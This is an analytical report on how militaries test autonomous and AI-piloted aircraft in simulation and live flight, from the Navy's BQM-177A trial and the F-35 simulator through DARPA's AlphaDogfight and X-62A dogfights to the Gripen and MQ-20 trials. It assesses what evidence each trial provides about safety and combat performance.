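Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real and simulated elements in one scenario. The live elements are real aircraft in flight. A virtual element is normally a simulated system operated by a real person, and a constructive element is entirely simulated. The Department advises starting with mostly constructive elements and adding virtual and live ones as the system matures.

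The US Navy held such a trial on 11 December 2025 at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California, according to the Navy's account, carried by Southern Maryland News Net. Hivemind, autonomy software from the company Shield AI, flew two BQM-177As, which are subsonic drones built as aerial targets. A virtual F/A-18 fighter led the mission and directed the drones to defend set patrol areas. When two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter those areas, the drones responded as ordered.

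The trial was a step towards the Navy's version of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft meant to extend the reach of its carrier air wings. The BQM-177A stood in for these aircraft. In an August demonstration, the Navy and Shield AI had already checked the drone's flight-control software and some basic autonomous behaviours. Veronica Wesson, who leads a project team in one of the Navy offices responsible, described the December event as the first flight of a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the remote-control operator's visual range.

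A trial like this can show that the software runs on a real aircraft's computer and controls the aircraft in real wind, and that the drones receive orders from the lead aircraft and carry them out in time. It can also test interfaces. The Navy used the trial to develop a standard set, which should make it easier to use autonomy software on different aircraft. These interfaces are likely to carry over well to a later aircraft, because a message format doesn't depend on the aircraft's shape.

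The trial could not show that the drones would find an enemy, because simulated aircraft give real sensors nothing to detect. It also could not show how the drones would fare against a clever opponent, because the simulated enemies could do only what their models allowed. The outcome of any simulated shot would have depended on a model of the weapon.

The BQM-177A is also only a surrogate for a future combat drone, which may turn more tightly, accelerate more slowly or carry different sensors. Engineers would have to repeat any test in which those differences matter.

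The Navy called the demonstration successful, but its account doesn't include a success rate, the number of attempts or a pass mark. The Navy also says the event validated the idea that surrogates speed up autonomy testing. The work took 16 months, which may well be fast, but a single project without a comparison cannot show that.

None of this counts against the trial, because its purpose was development. The rules are stricter if the results are to replace live data required in operational testing. Manual 5000.102 then applies to the combined environment, and the simulated parts must be validated and accredited even though some of the aircraft are real.

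### The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment

The F-35, a crewed stealth fighter, provides a large precedent for using simulation in operational testing. The Joint Simulation Environment (JSE) at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland combines a software model of the F-35, called "F-35-in-a-Box", with cockpits for friendly and enemy pilots and models of advanced air and ground threats.

The F-35 also flew many live missions, but the test ranges could not reproduce the full range of enemy threats. Radar signal emulators on the ground represented enemy air defences. According to DOT&E's *2023 Annual Report*, the simulation added modern threat types, in greater densities and with capabilities that the open-air ranges lacked. The test plan therefore required 64 missions in the JSE against modern threats already in service.

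The Pentagon had originally hoped to decide on full-rate production in December 2019, according to Navy Times' *DOD delays key F-35 tests, lowering chance of 2023 production decision* (2023), but the JSE was not ready. DOT&E's report on 2019 described it as far behind schedule, with verification, validation and accreditation still under way. Two years later, the 2021 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a chapter of its annual report, gave no date for the trials because verification and validation were still delaying them. Breaking Defense (2023) attributed the delays to technical problems and the pandemic. The programme's executive committee accredited the JSE "with limitations" on 1 September 2023, nearly four years after the Pentagon had hoped to make the production decision.

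After that, the trials took less than a month, and pilots flew the last of the 64 missions on 21 September. The 2023 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* divides them into 11 missions defending against enemy aircraft, 22 against cruise missiles and 31 that combined attacks on aircraft, ground targets and air defences.

The JSE went into these trials with 65 known deficiencies, some of them in the models of the F-35, the battlespace and the threats. DOT&E examined the measures to reduce their effects and concluded that the testing would be adequate. That judgement can be reasonable, because a flaw in how the simulator draws a coastline may not affect a mission against cruise missiles. But the public chapter doesn't list the 65 deficiencies, so outsiders cannot check how many were irrelevant to the trials.

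In testimony to a House subcommittee, Schmidt (2024), then the Director, counted 89 open-air missions and 75 live weapon events alongside the 64 simulated missions. He called the testing adequate to evaluate the F-35's overall mission capability in the scenarios and conditions the test plans specified. His judgment was about the testing, and DOT&E's findings on the F-35's effectiveness are in a classified report of February 2024.

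The Pentagon needed the JSE because its ranges lacked certain threats, so testers could not validate the models of those threats by flying against the real ones. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a model of foreign forces is valid, and it presumably has to rely heavily on intelligence. Live flights can still check the model of the F-35 itself. Seven months after the trials had ended, Schmidt told the subcommittee that data from a system that records and scores mock combat on the ranges were essential for validating the JSE. He also said that the F-22 and F-35 still had to be fully integrated into that system.

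The pilots in the JSE had learned to fly in real aircraft, so they could notice if the simulated F-35 handled oddly. An agent trained in the JSE could have learned over millions of practice missions what the simulator rewards, which the pilots had not done. The 2023 accreditation would therefore not settle whether the agent's results there were sound.

The accreditation does not extend to later versions of the F-35 either. The next software version for the simulated aircraft needed its own verification, validation and accreditation. In the 2024 edition of *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, DOT&E expected this to happen in fiscal year 2026, with the mission trials to follow.

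## How did an AI pilot get from simulation to dogfights with human pilots?

The Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme took machine-learning agents from a simulator into a real fighter aircraft in about three years. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, began the programme in 2019 and chose dogfighting, combat between aircraft close enough for the pilots to see each other, as the test problem. DARPA's larger aim was for pilots to trust an agent with the flying while they managed the rest of the battle.

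In slides from March 2021, Colonel Dan Javorsek, then the programme's manager, planned to move from simulation to small commercial drones, then to L-39 training jets and finally to an F-16 (Javorsek, 2021, *Air Combat Simulation and Training*). The actual sequence was different, and it continued after the dogfights with further projects on the same aircraft.

| Date | Aircraft under AI control | Opponent or threat |
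|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Simulated F-16 | Other agents, then a pilot in a simulator |
| December 2022 | X-62A | Simulated aircraft |
| September 2023 | X-62A | F-16s with human pilots |
| Late 2025 | X-62A | Simulated missile |
| April 2026 | X-62A | T-38 training jet with a human pilot |

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Before the main programme, DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether an algorithm could learn to dogfight. Eight teams took part: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. The smallest team was a four-person firm, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

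The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran the contest and built the simulator around JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft moves. *AlphaDogfight Trials*, a 2022 paper by DeMay, White and two APL colleagues, describes how the opponents became harder. APL's simplest agent flew straight and level at a fixed speed. A better one recognised the state of the fight and chose a scripted response, such as slowing sharply so that a pursuer would overshoot. The best was trained by reinforcement learning, fighting stored copies of its earlier versions. Whenever it won often enough, a copy of it was added to the collection it trained against.

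The teams fought APL's agents in November 2019 and January 2020, and each other's agents in May. The finals followed on 18–20 August 2020.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, a paper by the Lockheed Martin team (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), describes the scoring rules. An aircraft took damage while it was inside a cone two degrees wide that extended from its opponent's nose, at distances between 500 and 3,000 feet (about 150 to 900 metres). Damage was automatic, so neither side fired a simulated gun. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − *d*)/2,500, so it fell from 1 at 500 feet to zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck" that stood in for the ground. A fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

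Under these rules, the agents didn't have to learn when to fire. Ben Bell, the lead developer of Heron's agent, told Aviation Week that data for learning this were "really sparse". The rules also rewarded any position that kept the nose on the target, including a head-on approach.

Lockheed Martin's agent combined three separately trained networks, each with its own flying style. One was trained to get behind the opponent and stay there, and the other two to take shots, one aggressively and one conservatively. A fourth network chose among them ten times per simulated second. Heron trained a single agent, Falco, against a league of 102 others with different goals and flying styles.

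Falco beat Lockheed Martin's agent 16–4 in the final. Bell attributed much of the win to Falco's smooth control. Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, compared with 50 for Lockheed Martin's agent. When the two aircraft flew nose to nose and both were scoring, Falco kept its opponent in the narrow cone during the fractions of a second when the other agent's aim slipped.

The human opponent was an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. He fought Falco five times from neutral starting positions at various altitudes and lost every time, mostly to Falco's accurate shots as the aircraft first met. "Standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working," he said between rounds (Fortune, 2020).

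In the last fight, Banger turned out of the two aircraft's plane of manoeuvre and took the fight down towards the hard deck. This was a sensible place to look for a weakness, because Heron's agents had hit the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials. The team had spent the time before the final fixing this, and Banger survived longer than before but still lost. He was free to adapt between fights, while the rules did not allow the agents to learn during the event.

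Pope and colleagues report that their second-placed agent also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0. This second win makes it less likely that Heron won its short match by luck, but it does little to show that the simulator was realistic, because both agents took aggressive head-on shots in the same simulator and had the same information about their opponent.

### Did the agent win because it had perfect information?

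The simulator gave each agent the opponent's exact position, speed, attitude (which way the aircraft is pointing and banking) and health, without sensor noise. No real fighter has such data. John Venable, an Air Force veteran at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *Are The Days Of Manned Fighters REALLY Numbered?* that this spared the agent the harder half of a pilot's job. He divides the job into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and accepts that software can handle the last two. But a pilot first has to find the opponent, he says, and then judge from small visual cues how fast it is going and where it will turn.

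Venable once fought two F-16s alone, normally a losing position, but a radio fault forced his opponents to coordinate on the frequency he was using. He could hear what each was about to do, and he won all five fights. The agent in the trials knew far more than that about its opponent. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat* makes the same criticism and adds that, in a real aircraft, the agent would have needed perfect vision in every direction to know this much.

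Accuracy mattered because the scoring cone reaches only one degree to either side of the nose. A one-degree error in the opponent's measured direction would move a perfectly centred aim to the edge of the cone. At 1,000 feet, that is a sideways error of about 17 feet, roughly half the wingspan of an F-16. Old data would cause similar errors. If the opponent crosses at 600 feet per second, a position reading that is a tenth of a second old is off by 60 feet. A good agent can learn to predict some of that movement, but the opponent can change direction.

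The organisers partly addressed the agent's information advantage. DeMay and colleagues write that Banger's virtual-reality headset was meant to give him information matching the agent's. It showed the opponent's range, relative altitude and closing speed, along with an enlarged outline of the enemy aircraft. So he too had better information than he would have in a real cockpit.

This partly answers the complaint that the match was unfair, but a person has to read a display while flying, whereas an agent takes in every number at each step. It does not answer the complaint that the match was unrealistic, because a match in which both sides have information that neither would have in the air is still weak evidence about a real fight. DeMay and colleagues concede this, listing "perfect state information" among the unrealistic characteristics of the agents' wins. Javorsek also said that the AI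 had beaten the pilot in a "limited environment".

Testers could have measured how much the perfect data mattered by adding noise and delays, hiding the opponent whenever a realistic sensor would have lost sight of it, and recording how quickly the agent's win rate fell. By the August 2020 contest, Lockheed Martin's agent had not had to cope with imperfect or partial information, or with randomised simulations. The team planned to work on both afterwards.

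### What else the simulator left out

Banger sat in an ordinary chair. In a real F-16, the hard turns that Falco forced on him would have pressed him into his seat with several times his own weight, tiring him and making it difficult to look around. An agent does not feel these forces, so leaving them out favoured the human. Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the contest, lists their absence among the caveats, along with the restriction to one-against-one gun fights.

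American fighter pilots in practice fights must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not take a gunshot from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, where 180 degrees is head-on. The simulator enforced neither limit, and Javorsek said both aircraft were routinely breaking them. Dropping the limits made the fight more realistic in one respect, because they would not apply in real combat. But Banger had spent his career obeying them. He said he might not be comfortable steering towards a possible collision or taking that kind of head-on shot, and that the agent would exploit this.

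The agents' behavior also depended on the computer they ran on, so the exact hardware was part of the system under test even in simulation. Pope and colleagues ran identical networks on different models of graphics processor, gave them identical inputs and got outputs that differed by about a millionth. Because the agent acted 50 times per simulated second, these differences built up until the aircraft flew a different path, which sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, and retrained the agent with its inputs cut to six decimal places and its commands to two.

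### The first flights in the X-62A

DARPA was able to skip the small drones because it could use the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California can program to handle like other aircraft. A recent upgrade let AI agents control it, and a safety pilot on board could take over. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, by then the programme's manager, says that skipping the drones saved a year or more.

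Testers may have lost little knowledge about dogfighting by skipping the small-drone stage. An agent trained to fly a simulated F-16 would have had to relearn a good deal to fly a small drone, and much of what testers learned about its turns would not have applied to the fighter. But a drone crash would have been cheap, whereas the X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind and carries people.

In early December 2022, agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL flew the X-62A. DARPA mentions only "multiple flights over several days". Soha's *X-62 VISTA điều khiển bằng AI thực hiện thành công 27 vụ*, a Vietnamese news report, counts twelve flights, shared between ACE and a second programme on autonomous air combat. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports more than 17 hours of flight by an AI agent.

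The agents now had to control a real airframe and engine. Their opponents and weapons were still simulated, so testers could repeat a fight from various starting positions without risking a mid-air collision. Hefron said the team had no major problems but did "encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results", as he would expect in a move from virtual to live flight.

DARPA did not publish what the differences were, and some kinds would be more serious than others. If the aircraft turned slightly wider than in the simulator, an agent would lose some fights it should have won. If the controls lagged, as the interceptor's motors did, the aircraft might start swinging from side to side, which is dangerous near another aircraft. Either problem would fit Hefron's description. None of the differences was bad enough to stop the programme, and the flights gave developers real data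 for correcting the simulation.

### Dogfights with crewed F-16s

The agents also had to change before they could fly against people. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents that had beaten human pilots in simulation had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by exceeding its structural limits. Developers added these rules before the live flights. Defense News reports that the early agents had not yet learned combat training rules either. The software that flew in the X-62A therefore differed from the software that won in 2020, so the 5–0 result did not carry over to it. If the usual 135-degree limit applied in the live trials, it ruled out the kind of shot that had won Falco most of its fights.

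More test flights followed in April 2023. In September, the X-62A flew against human-piloted F-16s for two weeks. The Air Force's account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), describes how the AI began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacking, including nose-to-nose passes, only after those had gone safely. Some fights began with one aircraft already at a disadvantage.

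Starting with defence makes sense as a safety measure, though the Air Force does not explain its reasoning. When the AI defends, the human pilot is usually behind, can see the other aircraft, and can break off if the distance closes too fast. When the AI attacks, keeping a safe distance depends much more on the software. In a nose-to-nose pass, it depends on both the pilot and the software, and there is very little time to react.

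The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, presumably their combined speed. That distance is four times the 500-foot minimum in ordinary training, but at that speed they would have covered it in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who noticed a mistake only then could have done little about it. At these moments, safety probably depended more on the planned flight paths and the limits in the software than on the pilot with the override switch.

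Two pilots sat in the X-62A, monitoring its systems and switching between agents. They could disengage the AI independently of it, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the agents flew safely in those conditions, but it would be stronger if the Air Force had published the number of engagements and how often an automatic limit overrode an agent before a pilot needed to. As with the interceptor's safety monitor, an aircraft can have a clean record because another system keeps correcting its agent.

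Sources differ on the number of flights. Defense News counts 21 from December 2022 to September 2023, including the dogfights, while Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 before the dogfights. Kohler gives 21 test flights from the first installation of agents to the first fights with people, which supports the Defense News count. These figures don't show how many flights involved a crewed opponent.

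Across those 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Engineers loaded new versions from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes while it was in flight. This was one of the programme's achievements, because it let the team correct a problem within days instead of waiting months for the next trial. But the flights tested a series of versions from several developers, so no single agent has 21 flights' worth of evidence behind it.

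The Air Force and DARPA did not publish a win-loss record, and Hefron declined to give the outcome, citing classification. He told reporters the purpose was to show that "we can safely test these AI agents in a safety-critical air combat environment". By that standard, the AI could have lost every fight and still passed, provided it endangered no one.

### How did the agent know where its opponent was?

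Neither Kohler nor the two magazines' reports explain how the X-62A's agent located the crewed F-16. Most likely, the F-16 or the test range sent the F-16's position by radio, so the agent received ready-made data on the target. Later descriptions support this. When the X-62A flew intercepts with an infrared sensor in April 2026, Lockheed Martin described this as a move away from "simulated target data". New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* says that the X-62A and similar test aircraft typically relied on simulated sensor inputs before then. The X-62A had also yet to receive a radar in 2026.

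If the F-16 did report its own position, Venable's criticism also applies to the live dogfights, though less strongly. The agent would have had to handle small errors and delays in the data, which the 2020 simulator left out. But it still would not have had to find the F-16 against the ground, track it through a hard turn or recognize when it had lost track of it.

Testing this way makes sense because, as New Atlas points out, engineers try to isolate one problem at a time, and supplying the target's position would have ruled out a faulty sensor as the cause of a dangerous turn. But, as with the Navy's simulated enemies, such a trial cannot show that an aircraft can find its own targets.

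### Measuring whether pilots trust the AI

ACE also tried to measure how much pilots trusted the AI. Test pilots flew L-29 training jets at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physical responses. Researchers looked for signs of whether a pilot was relying on the AI to fight while handling larger battle-management tasks. In late January 2023, the Test Pilot School used simulators to study how well pilots and AI agents were aligned. DARPA planned X-62A flights later that year to calibrate trust, but gave no results in its announcement that February.

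Physical signs are useful because pilots may say they trust a system while still monitoring it closely. But a racing heart may mean that a pilot distrusts the agent, or only that the aircraft has just made a hard turn. Researchers would need to compare the readings with what the pilot did, such as where they looked and how well they managed their other tasks.

As with the interceptor's operators, pilots' trust should match the agent's reliability. After his defeat, Banger said he could not honestly claim to distrust the AI's ability to make fine movements and score hits. That trust is limited to a skill he had just watched at close range and does not extend to judging whether an aircraft is hostile.

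Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall showed his own confidence in the AI by riding in the X-62A in May 2024. According to *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024), the AI pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour with him on board. His ride may have influenced public opinion and perhaps some pilots, but it did not measure their trust.

### Evading a missile and using a real sensor

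Later flights of the X-62A moved beyond dogfighting. In late 2025, test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base received a simulated warning of an approaching surface-to-air missile, and the AI on board took evasive action (Defense One, *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile*, February 2026). The project, Have Remy, involved Test Pilot School students and Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced aircraft division. According to The Aviationist (2026), the agent had trained in Skunk Works' simulation engine and in a detailed F-16 simulator.

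Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* reports more than 100 test points, each a planned set of flight conditions. It describes "robust sim-to-real transfer", meaning what the agents had learned in simulation also worked in the air. Engineers could recreate the aircraft's real behaviour in simulation, fix a problem and send an update back within hours. If the company's description is right, this was a marked improvement on the unexplained differences of 2022. The paper does not state how closely a flight had to match the simulation to count as a success.

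Even a perfect match would not test the most important claim, that the manoeuvre would defeat a real missile. No missile was in the air, so that outcome depended on a model of the missile's seeker and how tightly it could turn. The missile warning was also simulated, so the AI did not have to detect the missile with a real sensor.

In April 2026, a project called HAVE HEAT addressed the sensor problem by equipping the X-62A with a Legion Pod, which detects and tracks aircraft by their heat. The agent used the pod's data to steer towards a crewed T-38. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. The agent had to act immediately on target data that contained real noise and gaps. This was the first publicly reported X-62A trial to directly address part of the perfect-information criticism.

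An intercept is easier for a sensor than a dogfight. The X-62A's target stayed mostly in front of it, whereas an opponent in a dogfight tries to get behind. Lockheed Martin does not mention any attempt by the T-38's pilot to escape. It reports 27 successful intercepts but does not say what counted as success or how many were attempted, so a success rate cannot be calculated.

The Test Pilot School ran a second project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, at the same time. According to the school's statement in EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the project put another company's agent on the aircraft and tested improved safety rules that keep an agent within limits set by its users. Such rules can stay in place when testers replace the agent, so this work may be more useful to later programmes than another dogfight.

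### Safe flight and combat performance

The case for ACE as a safety success is fairly strong. Learned agents controlled a fighter close to crewed aircraft, in manoeuvres that have killed experienced pilots, and the safety pilots never took over. The team achieved this by adding limits the simulator had lacked, flying against imaginary opponents first and leaving the nose-to-nose passes until late. The team never flew the agents without anyone on board or against opponents who ignored the training rules, so the flights did not show that the agents would be safe in those conditions.

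There is much less evidence on combat, and some claims went well beyond it. In slides from seven months after the AlphaDogfight final, Javorsek called it "not debatable" that human pilots without AI assistance would lose to an opponent who had it. A simulated gun fight with perfect data and one aircraft on each side cannot support that claim. He may be right, but showing it would require trials with missiles, several aircraft and sensors that can lose their target. The live dogfights could have provided some evidence, at least on close combat, but their results are secret.

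Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, argues that judging the programme by its dogfights "misses the point". He sees dogfighting as a problem that let the team start testing AI in the air, and says the lessons apply to any task given to an autonomous system. He is probably right about the methods for loading, limiting and supervising an agent, but the agents' skill is narrower, since learning to keep its nose on one F-16 does not teach an agent to escort a bomber.

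The next upgrade will give the X-62A a radar, more sensors and modern data links. The school could then let an agent search for a crewed opponent that is trying to avoid it, and compare the agent's score when it relies on its own sensors with its score when it receives the opponent's exact position.

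## What does a trial against human opponents show?

In the X-62A's dogfights in September 2023, a human pilot flew the opposing F-16, but the Air Force kept the results secret. Other developers have also tested autonomous systems against people, and some have published the results. How much these results prove depends mostly on what the rules allowed the human opponents to try and how well the opponents knew the system beforehand.

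A scripted target flies a path that testers chose, so it tends to expose only the weaknesses they already suspected. Human opponents change tactics after losing a round, set traps, and repeat whatever works. Suppose the interceptor can't stop one kind of approach, which makes up one in 10,000 of those its simulator generates. A hundred random runs would have about a 1 percent chance of including it. A drone pilot who notices that the interceptor's sensors never point down might find that approach in an afternoon.

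### Marines, somersaults and a cardboard box

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst and Army veteran, gives a well-known example in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA was developing a system to detect people approaching an infantry squad in a city. According to Task & Purpose's retelling, *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data, then tried to beat it on the seventh. Business Insider adds that the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle. Any Marine who touched it undetected would win.

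The system detected none of the eight Marines. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres. Two others approached under a cardboard box, and another walked up hidden behind fir branches.

The training data showed people walking, and that was roughly all the system had learned to recognise. Scharre calls this problem distributional shift: an AI trained on one kind of data has to interpret another. Six more days of training on walking Marines would probably have made the system better at detecting them, but no better at detecting Marines hidden in a box. The system might well have passed a conventional test with a new squad of walking Marines.

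The story is only one DARPA official's recollection of one day with a prototype, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. The game also tested the detector without the squad it was meant to help, and a human sentry would have heard the giggling. Still, eight people with no special equipment found a weakness in one day that six days of data collection had not revealed.

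The developers could have added boxes and somersaults to the training data, and the Marines would then have needed a new trick. Testers can measure progress by how long opponents take to find each new trick. If the first takes an hour and the fourth takes two weeks, the system is getting harder to beat, even though the opponents still win.

Pilots also use deception. The Star's *China’s red-eye AI just killed human pilots’ last hope to win* (2025) describes a Chinese study which found that existing air-combat AI predicts an opponent's path from its earlier movement and struggles when a human pilot moves suddenly. To address this, the researchers used an infrared camera to detect the small movements of an opponent's rudder and elevators that come before a manoeuvre. A pilot who knew about the camera could presumably try to fool the AI by beginning one turn and then reversing it. Testers would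 have to tell the pilots about the camera to find out whether this works.

### Choices that decide what a result means

The results depend on the opponents' skill and on how much they have practiced against this particular system. Suppose four expert drone pilots each fly five attacks a day against the interceptor. It stops 18 of the 20 attacks on the first day, then 14, 9 and 7 on the next three days. These daily scores are more useful than the overall figure of 60 percent (48 of 80), which doesn't describe any real enemy very well. An enemy who has never seen the interceptor may do about as badly as the pilots did on the first day, and one who has spent a month studying videos and wreckage may do as well as they did on the fourth.

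Practice can also favour the AI. Janes reports that in a series of Chinese simulator fights, an experienced pilot, Fang Guoyu, beat an AI opponent at first, but the AI learned from the fights and eventually he could not beat it. Both sides were changing, so the result depended partly on when the fights stopped. The last version of the AI was also a different system from the first. To measure how good one version is, testers have to stop it learning, as DARPA did for the AlphaDogfight final, and give the human time to study it.

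Testers need to give both sides the same aircraft and information if they want to compare the software's flying with a person's. If they want to find out whether the weapon would work in war, they should give each side the aircraft and information it would really have, even if that gives one side an advantage.

Testers can judge the system's flying skill without changing the opponents by also having a person fly its side. The interceptor's software may seem mediocre if it stops 12 of 20 attacks, but much better if a skilled operator, flying the same interceptor by remote control against the same pilots, stops only six. A similar comparison may soon be possible with fighters. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying an F-16, one of several ordinary fleet aircraft converted for autonomy. Testers could have the agent and a human pilot take turns flying that aircraft against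 the same opponent.

Safety limits affect who wins. If the interceptor has to turn back at the edge of the test range, an opponent who knows where the edge is can escape by crossing it. A drone pilot who must stay 150 metres away can't try to ram the interceptor. As with the safety monitor's interventions, testers should record every engagement that such a limit decided.

They also have to decide how far the opponent may depart from the plan. Telling the pilot when to turn and what height to hold is sensible on a first flight, but a pilot who follows those instructions does only what a scripted target could do for much less money.

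A computer model decides which shots hit, as in the X-62A's missile trial, and its errors matter more at long range. Suppose the model assumes a missile can catch a turning target from 50 kilometres away, when the real missile can only catch it from 40. An agent that always fires at 45 kilometres will be credited in the trial with hits that would miss in combat.

Finally, someone has to score the trial. This was easy in the Marines' game, because a Marine either touched the robot undetected or did not. Scoring air combat takes more judgement, for example about whether to count a shot fired a second after the shooter's own simulated death. Testers should set the rules for such cases before the first flight, and the scorer should preferably not work for the company that built the system.

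### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A report that an AI "succeeded" against a human pilot could mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence: that the AI flew safely near people, that it beat the pilots it faced under the trial's rules, or that it would improve a force's results in a mission.

The evidence for safety is how close the aircraft came, how often a pilot or an automatic monitor had to take over, and in what manoeuvres, regardless of the score. To support a claim about winning, testers need the score and all the choices described above. *Recent Progress of AI-Based Intelligent Air-Confrontation Technology Test and Verification Framework* (2025), a review by researchers at the Chinese Flight Test Establishment and other institutions, credits DARPA's programme with "outperforming human pilots" in a full-scale fighter. The agents may have done so, but no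 published score from the X-62A's dogfights supports the claim.

The claim about missions needs a comparison. For example, the same unit might defend an airfield against the same attackers for several days with the interceptor and several days without it. Winning duels doesn't guarantee a better result. If the unit has 20 interceptors and the attackers open with 30 cheap decoys, the unit may destroy 20 decoys and have no interceptors left to stop the real attack. Conversely, an uncrewed fighter that loses two fights out of three may still be worth having if each loss uses up an enemy missile that would otherwise have been fired at a crewed aircraft.

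### Three trials with aircraft

Saab, the Swedish maker of the Gripen fighter, and Helsing, a German defence company, flew an AI agent called Centaur in a Gripen E three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. They used the flights to practise combat beyond visual range, in which pilots too far apart to see each other fight with sensors and missiles. According to Saab's press release, carried by Joint Forces News as *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), Centaur took control, flew complex manoeuvres and cued the pilot to fire.

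Only the third flight had a human opponent, who flew a Gripen D. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) says the first two flights took place "via a simulator". However, Janes quotes an official saying that a Gripen E took off with the agent on board on 28 May, so Shephard may mean that the opponents were simulated.

The Gripen trial was stronger than the 2023 dogfights in one respect. The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the Gripen E's own sensors supplied the data on the target. The X-62A flew intercepts with a real sensor ten months later. GovCon Exec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet* adds that the trials tested Centaur with changing mission conditions and with essential data missing. These tests address the complaint about perfect information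 more directly than a win would have.

The trial is less informative about how well Centaur fights. A list of manoeuvres and firing cues does not show how often it won. The Gripen D is also an older model than the E, so even a clear win could have been partly due to Centaur's better aircraft. Testers could separate the aircraft's effect from Centaur's by having a human pilot fly the Gripen E against the same opponent. The flights are also weak evidence about safety at close quarters, because aircraft fighting at long range have little reason to come near each other.

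In November 2026 Saab announced that it had flown its own agents on the Gripen E, also in scenarios beyond visual range. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026) reports that the agents' ability in this kind of combat "has now been validated under real flight conditions", but mentions neither an opponent nor a score. Saab expects the technology could enter operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*. Operational testing would be a reasonable next step, but for operational use a buyer would want to know who the agents fought and how often they lost.

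General Atomics, an American drone maker, reported that on 18 January 2026 its MQ-20 Avenger intercepted a crewed aircraft of undisclosed type and made a simulated kill. The MQ-20 is a jet-powered drone, used in this test as a stand-in for a Collaborative Combat Aircraft. According to New Atlas' *Autonomous MQ-20 Avenger aces simulated air-to-air kill*, which relies on the company's account, the drone detected the target with a live infrared sensor, and its onboard computers built a track, predicted the target's course and worked out an intercept. The drone then took a simulated shot, which was recorded in the flight data as a kill. It stayed inside its permitted zone and out of the prohibited ones throughout.

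New Atlas does not report whether the pilot tried to escape, which matters a great deal because an infrared sensor measures a target's direction well but its distance poorly. Software can estimate the distance from how the direction changes as the drone moves, but this works best when the target flies steadily. A pilot who kept changing course would have been harder to track and predict. The trial is good evidence that a real sensor, the autonomy software and a simulated weapon worked together on one aircraft, and that the aircraft stayed within its boundaries. It is much weaker evidence of how the system would perform against a pilot who was trying to win.

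The Chinese trial has the clearest account of a person trying to win. South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report* describes a fight between two small fixed-wing drones, one with an AI on board and the other flown by a pilot on the ground. *Air combat maneuver decision-making test based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) probably describes the same trial. Its journal and month of submission match those in the newspaper report, and the senior researcher's name is nearly the same. If so, the trial took place before October 2022 and the AI was a learned agent.

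The human moved first, but the AI got behind him. He dived, hoping that the AI would follow him into the ground, but it waited for him to pull up. He then slowed suddenly and changed course to make it overshoot, but that failed too. After about 90 seconds, the team stopped the fight because he could not get away from the AI.

The agent survived at least two deliberate traps in real flight, which is more than most published trials have shown. But the human pilot was on the ground, where he could not feel the aircraft move and may have seen little of what was around it, while the AI made 1,000 decisions a second and could use data from sensors both on the ground and on board. The newspaper does not report how skilled the pilot was or how much he had practised. The researchers concluded that the dogfight proved AI piloting was technically feasible, which seems fair. They also wrote that an era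 in which AI would be "the king" of air combat was already on the horizon, but a minute and a half of flight with two small drones is not enough evidence for that claim.

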